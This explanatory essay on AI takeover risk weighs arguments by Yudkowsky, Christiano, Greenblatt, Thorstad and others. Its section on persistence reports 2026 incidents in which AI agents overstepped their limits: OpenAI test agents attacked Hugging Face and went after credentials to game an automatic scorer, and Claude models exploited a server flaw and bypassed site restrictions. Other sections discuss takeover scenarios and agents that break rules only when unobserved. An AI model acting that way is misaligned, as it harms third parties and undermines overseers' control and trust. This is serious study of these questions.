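### Whether the system would want ever more

The argument about sunlight assumes that an AI would want a great deal of it. If every superintelligence wanted only a few gigawatts, roughly the output of a few large power stations, none would surround the Sun to collect its light. Yudkowsky acknowledges this assumption and offers several arguments for it.

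Yudkowsky's simplest argument is that even if many AIs were easygoing, companies would keep building them until they had one that wasn't. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and never bothered anyone. OpenAI would consider this a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would continue. Companies want AI that can do very hard things, such as curing cancer, and Yudkowsky doubts that a system could do them without persistence.

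People might therefore not be safe even if each system is very likely to be easily satisfied. If developers built 20 superintelligences and each independently had a 95% chance of being easily satisfied, there would be only about a 36% chance that all 20 were. The real chance could be higher, because systems trained in similar ways would probably turn out alike.

AIs with modest goals might also stop the ambitious one. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would still want to keep them, so it would have a reason to oppose a rival that wanted all the sunlight. Podcast host Liron Shapira and AI researcher Craig Kaplan debated in 2026 whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive beside a "Caesar" that wanted to conquer the universe. Kaplan thinks a network of AIs would be safer than a single one because they could check each other's work faster than people can think. That is plausible if the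 systems are similar in strength, but the ambitious one would be gathering more resources than the others.

Yudkowsky also argues that an easygoing AI might not stay easygoing in practice. "Easily satisfied" can mean that an AI wants only a limited amount of something, or that it is also content with a limited chance of getting it.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep one factory running, and ordinary precautions give it a 99% chance of success. Seizing the region's power supply would raise that chance to 99.9%. An AI aiming for the highest possible chance would seize the power supply, then look for other resources that would raise it further. It would leave the neighbors alone only if 99% were enough, or if the extra security weren't worth the effort.

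The second kind of AI is called a satisficer, because it accepts any plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky points out that building a far more ambitious AI to run the factory would also be good enough. For a system that favors low effort, handing over the job might be the easiest plan. The satisficer could also rewrite its own code to become the ambitious system.

This shows that a satisficer might accept a drastic plan, but not that it would choose one. A modest plan would also be good enough, and an AI with any dislike of drastic changes would prefer the modest plan. Someone would have to give the AI that dislike and make sure it lasted as the AI changed.

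Yudkowsky's last argument is that training may leave an AI with a hundred wants rather than one. Ninety-nine of them could be easy to satisfy, but if the last could always be met a little better with more energy, the AI would have a reason to enclose the Sun. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on how strong the last want is compared with the others. An AI that wanted more energy a little and disliked disturbing its surroundings a lot might still leave the Sun alone.

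Modest behavior from a weak AI wouldn't settle how it would act once it was powerful, because it might never have had a chance to do anything else. Yudkowsky remarks that someone may think an unambitious friend has no wish to run the universe, but nobody has ever offered the friend that chance.

### Persistence in today's AI agents

In 2024, Yudkowsky cited OpenAI's o1 model as a sign of where AI was heading. OpenAI had tested whether o1 could break into a piece of software, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. o1 found another fault in the test setup, used it to start the software and got the answer that way. Yudkowsky thought this was a natural result of training. OpenAI had rewarded o1 for chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught it to notice errors, go back and try something else.

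He also compares AI to the chess program Stockfish, which plays hard for every pawn. Someone could build a version that gave pawns away once it was sure to win, but it would not be simpler to build.

Stockfish plays persistently to win, but it will never try to acquire a second computer, because it has no aims outside the game. An AI agent could pursue a task just as persistently and be equally uninterested in anything else. But Stockfish represents only the game, while an agent can also represent the outside world and may find things there that are useful for its task.

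Far more capable agents did this in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

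Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done as set. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs in it. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and that search led to the attack. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent much of their effort on getting around this check, which OpenAI had not actually included.

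The investigators looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had AI agents do the sorting and didn't have time to check it carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong. Still, the agents attacked mostly to pass the test. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

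Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes milder cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Its Claude models had exploited a flaw in a university's server, submitted real forms that they shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on public data. Anthropic described most of this as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. In the university case, Claude ran into an error in an online analysis tool and used the flaw to complete its calculations. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that some of the sites belonged to government agencies and that Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

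These incidents support Yudkowsky's claim that training can produce AI that is hard to discourage. They also show that an AI with a narrow aim may seek things far outside its task. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and two-thirds of the sample showed interest in infrastructure or credentials that might be useful for more than one purpose. If an AI's aim is limited but impossible to achieve, the AI can put as much effort into it as it is capable of.

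They are much weaker evidence that AI will want ever more. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the university case. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen that it was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Some of the agents at OpenAI risked failing their tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. Systems that each wanted to survive and gather resources for themselves would probably not do this, although a group working toward a shared aim might.

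The incidents also complicate Yudkowsky's point about developers, because companies want AI that keeps trying but doesn't break into other people's computers. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions. If this works, developers could select for AI that is persistent within limits. But they might instead select for AI that breaks the rules only when it doesn't expect to get caught.

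Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the July behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Better evidence about unlimited aims would come from agents that had succeeded at their tasks and still had time, computing power and a chance to acquire more. The July transcripts can't provide that evidence because the agents' runs ended when they submitted their answers.

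## Whether a little concern for people would be enough to save them

An AI that is totally indifferent to people may kill them, but Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano think sparing people would take so few of its resources that a very slight concern for them could be enough. The dispute is over how likely an AI is to have such a concern and whether it would act on it.

### The price of sparing people

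In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Most of this gain would come from saving time, since an AI that wanted people to live would have to slow its industry down or move them first. In Redwood Research's notes on takeover, Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

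The cost of a delay depends on how much of the universe it puts out of reach. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, even a probe traveling at almost the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year. Since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, a delay of *t* years loses a share of roughly

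3*t* / 16.5 billion

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.8 billion |

An AI could save people in several ways. Uploading them, which means scanning their brains in enough detail to run their minds as computer programs, would probably take the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks it might take about a trillionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans outside would take more. Keeping Earth livable would take the most, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, he estimates that doing more of the industrial growth in space to protect Earth would take under three extra years, and probably under one.

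An AI willing to use only a trillionth of its resources might therefore save people in a form that many would reject. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person didn't want it, but one commenter replied that many people would find uploading more frightening than dying. Another pointed out that an AI could store the uploads without running them, and Greenblatt agreed that this would amount to death.

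### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would happily spend more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks minds get their preferences through a messy process, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. He could see putting the chance that an AI would care slightly as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

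Christiano and Soares argued about this at length, and other researchers took up their argument in 2024. Christiano's main evidence was that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, do care a little about weaker creatures. He thought humanity would collectively give such creatures more than a millionth of its resources. This concern evolved without anyone trying to produce it, and it takes so few resources that there is hardly any pressure against it. AI developers, by contrast, train their systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well.

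One objection did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped human feelings while people were not very clever, but developers keep training AI as it becomes more capable, so they might eventually train a small, useless concern for people out of it. Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness were a real disadvantage during training. It could be one for an AI that developers reward only for finishing tasks, but that is less likely if they also penalize it for hurting people.

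Soares doubted that human kindness was the right sort. He thought that if people met a young alien civilization, they would be more likely to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than to give them what they wanted. Christiano answered that if the aliens hated this help, ordinary people would try something else. By the end, Soares conceded that it was somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people around and warp them to suit its own preferences, rather than kill them.

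An AI might also leave people alone without caring about their happiness. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that an AI trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other creatures. It wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid trampling on those already here. It would need to recognize that blocking a planet's sunlight counts as trampling on the people who live there, though it wouldn't need a detailed idea of a good human life.

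### Caring about the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever it encountered in training. Even if it did, and one of its millions of preferences was for "free people getting what they want", they think this would probably turn out badly.

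A little concern for people might not be enough to save them, because the AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on that concern. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give anesthetics to animals that parasites are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change things about people.

Another problem is that a little concern for people could take many forms. An AI might grant any wish that takes only a small amount of energy, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might decide that nearly all animals count equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples and don't predict any of them.

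*Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details. A very different mind might fill in those details differently and end up with something people wouldn't recognize as kindness. Kindness might also change with power, as it sometimes does in humans.

Not all of these examples end in extinction. A wish that destroys humanity would, and a paradise for nematodes might, but people stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive. The argument is therefore stronger against the hope that slight concern would give people a good future than against the hope that it would keep them alive. Christiano could also reply that an AI that understood people well enough to grant their wishes would know they didn't want to die. Whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on whether it cared about people's own view of what happened to them.

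### Kindness in today's models

Today's chatbots usually treat people well, which seems to support Christiano's side. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against concluding that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. It may act that way for reasons that no longer apply once it is smarter and has far more options. A language model can also produce kind words because it is good at predicting what a kind person would say, whatever its own aims are.

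Some of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 expressed scruples and then ignored them. This suggests that a small concern may not restrain an AI when it conflicts with a goal, though it doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if people's lives had been at stake.

A model's stated choices may also be a poor guide to what it would do over a long project. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagined a model that chooses somewhat at random, picking the options it likes better more often. Suppose it chooses to preserve Earth 10% of the time when asked once. If preserving Earth takes ten separate decisions, and the model chooses independently each time, its chance of carrying the plan through is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. A real agent would probably be more consistent, because it could remember its plan and stick to it, but that would help people only if the plan was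 to preserve Earth.

Concern for people might also disappear as an AI came to understand the world better. Oliver Habryka, who joined the debate between Christiano and Soares, compared this to what happened to belief in gods. Someone from an ancient society might be dismayed that later generations gave nothing to the spirits that made their crops grow. The later generations wouldn't feel they had become callous, because they no longer thought in terms of spirits. A superintelligence might similarly decide that "what existing humans want" was a confused idea. Christiano doubted that people would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had longer to think, and he saw no special reason to expect this of AI.

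### Why an AI that cares might still not pay

Greenblatt usually describes slight concern for people as a willingness to spend a small share of one's resources on them. A commenter on his notes objected that most preferences don't work this way. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI might like having humans around but prefer another galaxy.

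Another commenter gave an example of an AI that would accept a delay to spare people. It loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, as much as it would gain from 8 million stars. But if the delay meant losing a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the AI would give up 100 trillion points by waiting, so it would let everyone die even though it cared about each of them.

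Greenblatt replied that he meant concern that doesn't shrink to nothing as the AI gains resources. He said that even people who try to do the most good overall mostly wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This is true of people, but critics doubt that it would be true of an AI trained to get as much as possible of whatever it wanted. The fact that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources is therefore reassuring only if the AI judges what it gives up as a share of what it has, or values people's survival more than a galaxy.

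The calculation of lost galaxies also assumes a very patient AI. If an AI values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the total value it expects by about 0.08%. That is about 55 million times the loss in the table above. Greenblatt recognizes this problem but notes that most impatient AIs would be less likely to attempt a takeover, because they would care less about later gains. They would also be more willing to accept a deal with people.

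Competition between AIs could also make it harder to spare people, and the AIs that spread most might be those that cared least about anything else. Greenblatt doubts that this process would remove a slight concern for people, because an AI with another aim can still pursue power first and act on that aim later. He is also fairly optimistic that AIs would learn to cooperate before their competition boiled the oceans.

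An AI that cared a little about people might also neglect to save them. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never act well on tiny priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their other work. Someone has to notice the opportunity and make a plan, which may take more effort than the goal seems worth. He thinks a superintelligence running a vast industrial expansion might do better, since it would have to plan what happened to Earth anyway. He considers it plausible but unlikely that people would die from such neglect.

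### Payment from other civilizations

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else paid it to. In the simplest version, the AI scans people's brains before destroying humanity and keeps the data in case it later meets aliens who want to buy it. Soares considers this plausible, but he points out that people who ask why an AI would kill them usually hope to be left alone, not sold to aliens.

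Alien buyers might not want living people on Earth. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes argued that some would prefer untouched copies that had never been run, and that an AI could sell a stored scan to more kinds of buyer than it could a living society. Greenblatt answered that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for people as killing them. The aliens would also have to care about humanity in particular. Another commenter thought few would, since most kind aliens could make up for the loss of humanity by creating a trillion happy beings elsewhere.

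A stranger proposal is that people in a world where things had gone better could reward the AI themselves. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggested that if humanity succeeds in aligning AI, it should later run many simulations of AIs that appear to have just taken over. It would give each one that spared its simulated humans perhaps ten real planets to use as it liked. A real AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If leaving Earth alone meant giving up one planet, the AI would do better to spare people whenever it thought the chance of being in a simulation was above one in eleven.

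Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom discusses it briefly in *Superintelligence*, where he calls it anthropic capture. The idea resembles acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each help the other because they predict that the other will do the same. Here the parties might live in different branches of the universe, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

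Lucius Bushnaq replied that AIs could run simulations too. Suppose people win in one branch out of 1,000 and run a million simulations there, an average of 1,000 per branch. If the AIs that won in the other branches each ran 100,000 simulations, a young AI would have only about a 1% chance of being in a simulation run by people. Matolcsi answered that running the simulations would take few resources and that most would go to the rewards. An AI that simply wanted as many planets as possible wouldn't commit more resources than people who were willing to give up much more than one planet to save Earth.

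However, the offer may not be credible. Wei Dai argued that nobody alive today can make humanity's descendants honor it, and that they will be safe by then and may see no reason to. Matolcsi compared the promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, and thought a rich adult would usually keep such a promise. Dai was less sure, because people in the far future might have a better use for every planet.

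Soares's main objection was that there might not be enough survivors to pay. Let *s* be the share of branches in which people survive, *x* the share of their universe that they offer, and *f* the share that an AI gives up by sparing people. The offer covers the cost only if

*xs* / (1 − *s*) > *f*

If *f* were a billionth and people survived in 10% of branches, they would have to offer only about nine billionths of what they had. If they survived in one branch out of a million, they would have to offer a thousandth, and with one out of a billion they would have to offer everything. Soares thought people might survive in a far smaller share of the branches that split off from ours shortly before the AI took over, because by then the outcome would be almost certain. If that share were 1 in 2⁷⁵, the survivors couldn't get even one star for each failed branch by trading away their entire universe.

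Giving humanity a 50% chance of success doesn't imply that half the branches survive. Alignment may be equally easy or hard in nearly every branch, in which case nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail, and the 50% describes only uncertainty about which. Supporters of the trade compare it to insurance that everyone buys before learning how risky their situation is. Critics reply that other civilizations might not want to share a policy with one as reckless as ours, just as people wouldn't join a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker.

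Matolcsi's proposal also requires the AI to take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, and to care about rewards outside the world it can see. Matolcsi thought that actually running many simulations might make some AIs easier to persuade, but others in the debate saw this as an attempt to fool a superintelligence, which might not work for long.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Redwood Research's estimate of deaths after an AI takeover depends heavily on these arguments about concern and payment. Greenblatt starts with the risk from industrial expansion:

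1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, whether from its own values or from trade. He gives a 20% chance that this would not be enough. A small motivation therefore exists and suffices with a probability of 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
2. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a large motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The result is now 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.
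3. That leaves 28%. Some AIs might not want a fast industrial expansion at all, so he puts the chance that it kills a large fraction of people at 25%. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%, which is included in the 25%.

He then adds two other dangers. The first is that the AI might want to kill or remake people, perhaps because training gave it an odd preference about humans. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction and an 8% chance of causing many deaths. The second is the fight for power, which he gives a 5% chance of causing extinction if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. A slight concern for people would do little to reduce either danger.

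Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24%. If they are independent, the combined chance is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the other cases, he expects 35% of people to die on average, so the overall expected share of people who die is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51%.

The arithmetic is correct, but every input is a personal judgment, and the 85% matters most. In a later comment on Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt split it into parts. He put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them sufficient reason at about 75%, provided they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one would hold would be 84%. But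 he agreed that they were linked, since both depend on how natural it is for intelligent beings to care about others.

Most of the hope in Greenblatt's estimate comes from the possibility that others would trade with the AI to keep people alive. If a reader gives no weight to trade but accepts his other figures, the chance that the AI has a small motivation to spare people falls from 85% to 35%, and the chance that this motivation exists and is enough falls from 68% to 28%. One commenter put the chance of any such motivation at no more than 10% to 15%, most of it from trade with aliens. Greenblatt later became less hopeful. He raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

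### A prediction of nearly everyone or almost no one

A 2026 reply to Greenblatt reached a much higher figure: if AI takes over, about 89% of people would be expected to die. The reply put the overall chance of extinction, or of only a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, at 29%. It gave an 8% chance that superintelligence would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. These numbers give 89%, or (29 + 4) / 37, if all the cases in the first two groups are takeovers, none in the third are, and half of humanity dies on average in the second.

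The reply is that outcomes in the middle are unlikely because defenses tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep most patients alive during a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. In fatal airliner crashes, it is more common for everyone on board to die or for most people to survive than for about half to die. But an airliner's passengers are all in one place, whereas humanity is spread over a planet, so a disaster could more easily kill some people and miss others.

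Greenblatt's 35% is also an average. A mixture of very deadly and nearly bloodless takeovers could produce it, so it doesn't mean he expects about a third of people to die in a typical case.

The reply's better argument is that people wouldn't wait quietly while industry boiled the oceans. They would fight, and an AI that cared about them only slightly might find it easier to kill them than to keep subduing them. This challenges Greenblatt's estimate of how long sparing people would delay the AI, because a month is enough time to round people up and build shelters but not to fight a long war. How much delay a war would add depends on how superior the AI was by then. If it could disarm everyone within days, resistance would add little. If it couldn't, it might care enough about people to accept the delay of building shelters, but not the further delay of fighting with restraint.

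## Whether the danger ends once superintelligence exists

The claim that most of the danger lies in the transition assumes that the centuries after it will be much safer. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for this assumption are weak, and has worked out how much depends on it.

### Thorstad's model

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad examines two beliefs that often go together: that existential risk this century is very high, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. His example of a very high risk is 20%, close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the period to 2100. Thorstad argues that the first belief doesn't support the second unless the risk later falls a long way, even though preventing a likely disaster sounds more useful than preventing an unlikely one.

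His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, this comes to 4*v*. Removing all of this century's risk, without changing the risk in later centuries, would raise it to 5*v*. The gain is *v*, and it would still be *v* if *r* were 2% or 50%. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove this century, but it also means that people who survive the century can expect less time afterwards, and these two effects cancel exactly.

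The value of a century of human life, *v*, is large but not astronomical. On this model, an action that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth at most a trillionth of *v*, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

Other changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the gain from removing this century's risk is 5*v*, and if it grows with the square of that number, the gain is 45*v*. Cutting the risk by 90% in every future century would also gain 45*v*.

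The time of perils hypothesis makes a much bigger difference. Suppose that the high risk *r* lasts for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to *r*′. The gain from removing this century's risk becomes

*v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *r*′)/*r*′

The first part of the gain is the extra value people can expect during the dangerous centuries. The second is the increase in their chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the danger lasts one century and the later risk is 0.1% per century, a safe future is worth 999*v*. The total gain is 0.2*v* + 199.8*v*, or 200*v*.

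With a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period, Thorstad's formula gives these gains:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 4*v* | 1.3*v* |
| 0.1% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 28*v* | 4*v* |
| 0.01% | 2,000*v* | 1,600*v* | 270*v* | 30*v* |

Thorstad compares a long dangerous period to a year in which someone has a 20% chance of dying every day. That person will almost certainly die whatever they do today, so they might as well enjoy the day. If the danger lasted only a weekend, it would make sense to try hard to survive it.

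Superintelligence could make the dangerous period short, since the transition might take years rather than centuries. It is more doubtful that the risk would then fall far enough and stay low for long enough. If it fell to 0.1% per century for a thousand years and then returned to 20%, the gain from removing this century's risk would be only about 3*v*, because nearly all of the 200*v* comes from the time after those thousand years.

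People who believe in a time of perils don't have to be sure of it, because even a 10% chance of a very long future can dominate the calculation, as Bernard (2023) points out in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities. If there is a 10% chance that the risk per century falls permanently to 0.1% and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected gain is about 21*v*. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. A constant risk of 20% per century implies only about a one in five billion chance of lasting another 100 centuries, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure that humanity won't last that long.

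This is a good reply to the claim that preventing extinction has only modest value, but it doesn't show that the danger will end. In the example with a gain of 21*v*, there is still a 90% chance that the danger continues.

### Why the later risk might be low

Many people think existential risk is high because new technology has made it possible to destroy humanity. Thorstad replies that later technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will keep rising. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain how people will learn to manage the danger, and he considers three explanations.

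One argument that the risk will fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to estimate what unity could achieve. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people a government acts for by 20 if its country now has 5% of the world's population, but by only about six for India or China. A government might then take existential risk up to 20 times as seriously, but cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% means reducing it 200-fold. This is a rough estimate because a government that cared 20 times as much might cut the risk by a factor of more or less than 20. Still, it puts the burden of proof on those who expect wisdom to be enough.

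Another explanation is that humanity will become rich enough to afford safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on protecting themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which this spending eventually drives existential risk toward zero. Thorstad considers it one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several doubts. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them toward it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer that others pay.

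*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which faster growth brings human extinction sooner. In this case, AI runs the world without reducing existential risk, and the risk rises with consumption, so humanity is certain to go extinct eventually.

The last of the three explanations is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Thorstad accepts that this would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad also doubts that a superintelligence able to take over Earth would struggle to deal with a few colonists on Mars. Colonies around distant stars would be safer but would take many millennia to build.

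Thorstad deliberately leaves out the explanation most relevant here, that AI itself could end the time of perils. He says it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. His model therefore shows how much protection AI would have to provide, but gives no reason to think AI couldn't provide it.

Five of the podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' catalogue expect superintelligence to neutralize other existential threats, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that it could reduce most of them. That protection might last. According to the newsletter Future Matters, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people could make very stable, long-lived institutions possible for the first time in history. A human government changes as its members die and their successors want different things, whereas an AI could keep the same aims and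 copy itself exactly.

A stable institution could just as easily preserve a dictatorship, so this argument supports a lasting fall in extinction risk better than it supports a good future. Bernard lists other things that would have to be true for aligned AI to end the danger:

- It can deal with every other existential risk.
- It can stop anyone from deploying a misaligned AI later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
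- Nobody with bad intentions ever gains control of it.
- No unknown danger catches it unprepared.

If the five conditions were independent and each were 75% likely, there would be a 24% chance that all of them were true. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%. The real figure is probably higher because the conditions are linked. As Bernard notes, an AI able to solve other existential risks is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival.

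Keeping AI systems aligned is especially hard if they keep building their successors. If each generation lasts one year, each handover would need to be about 99.999% reliable to keep the risk from misalignment at 0.1% per century. A superintelligence might be able to check its successor that well, but people would find it hard to confirm that it had.

Weapons in human hands are another danger that could outlast the transition. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) calculated what would happen if many biologists knew how to make a microbe that could end civilization. If 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization this way, its median lifespan would be 231 years, or 23 years with 30,000 such people.

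Sotos concluded that adding a superintelligence would make little difference, since one no more dangerous than any of the 3,000 biologists would shorten civilization's median survival time by only 28 days. That conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous the superintelligence is assumed to be. Sotos also considers one with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. Still, the calculation does show that the arrival of superintelligence wouldn't make the biologists harmless. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly argues that the basic danger is that superintelligence would give people power and easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control.

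Someone has to stop people from misusing that power, and a system with no interest in people has little reason to do it. This makes it hard to claim both that the transition is the most dangerous period and that a superintelligence would leave people alone. The best reason to expect safer centuries after the transition is that a superintelligence would protect people, but an indifferent one would let them die in a pandemic or a nuclear war that didn't affect its plans. In the survival formula, a dangerous transition that leaves the later yearly risk unchanged only makes survival less likely.

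### Dangers with no single peak

Most accounts of AI catastrophe include a decisive moment. Ord writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the point where we failed". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the risk of such a moment decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms add up until they pass a critical threshold. For instance, years of AI-generated propaganda and cyberattacks might leave a country unable to cope with a crisis it would once have survived. People usually classify these smaller harms as social or ethical problems rather than threats to human existence.

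Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and wages and other payments for labor have made up around 60% for more than a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money to pay them because someone wants the customer's work too.

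If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. Workers could no longer win concessions by going on strike. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need to keep citizens productive or give them a say. Harsh governments and economies in the past depended on human labor and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but that limit would disappear if AI did the work.

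Competition would push people to give up control. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose business to one that let AI act without waiting, and companies made rich by AI could pay to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Solving alignment in the usual sense wouldn't be enough, because each AI might do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost control.

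Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, perhaps through government payments or shares in AI companies, but the economy increasingly serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The first could turn into the second, because people who can't defend the payments they live on could lose those payments.

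The argument may underestimate what voters and courts can do. Norway has remained a democracy while earning huge sums from oil, so a government doesn't necessarily turn against its citizens when it needs less of their tax money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police its streets and serve in its army, and no country has yet had to keep its institutions loyal to people whose work it didn't need at all.

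*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power plants and a great deal of investment. A society in serious disorder might be unable to maintain them, and its collapse could halt AI progress before AI replaced everyone. This objection is stronger against scenarios of mounting chaos than against relative disempowerment, where the economy keeps growing and most people may feel better off for years.

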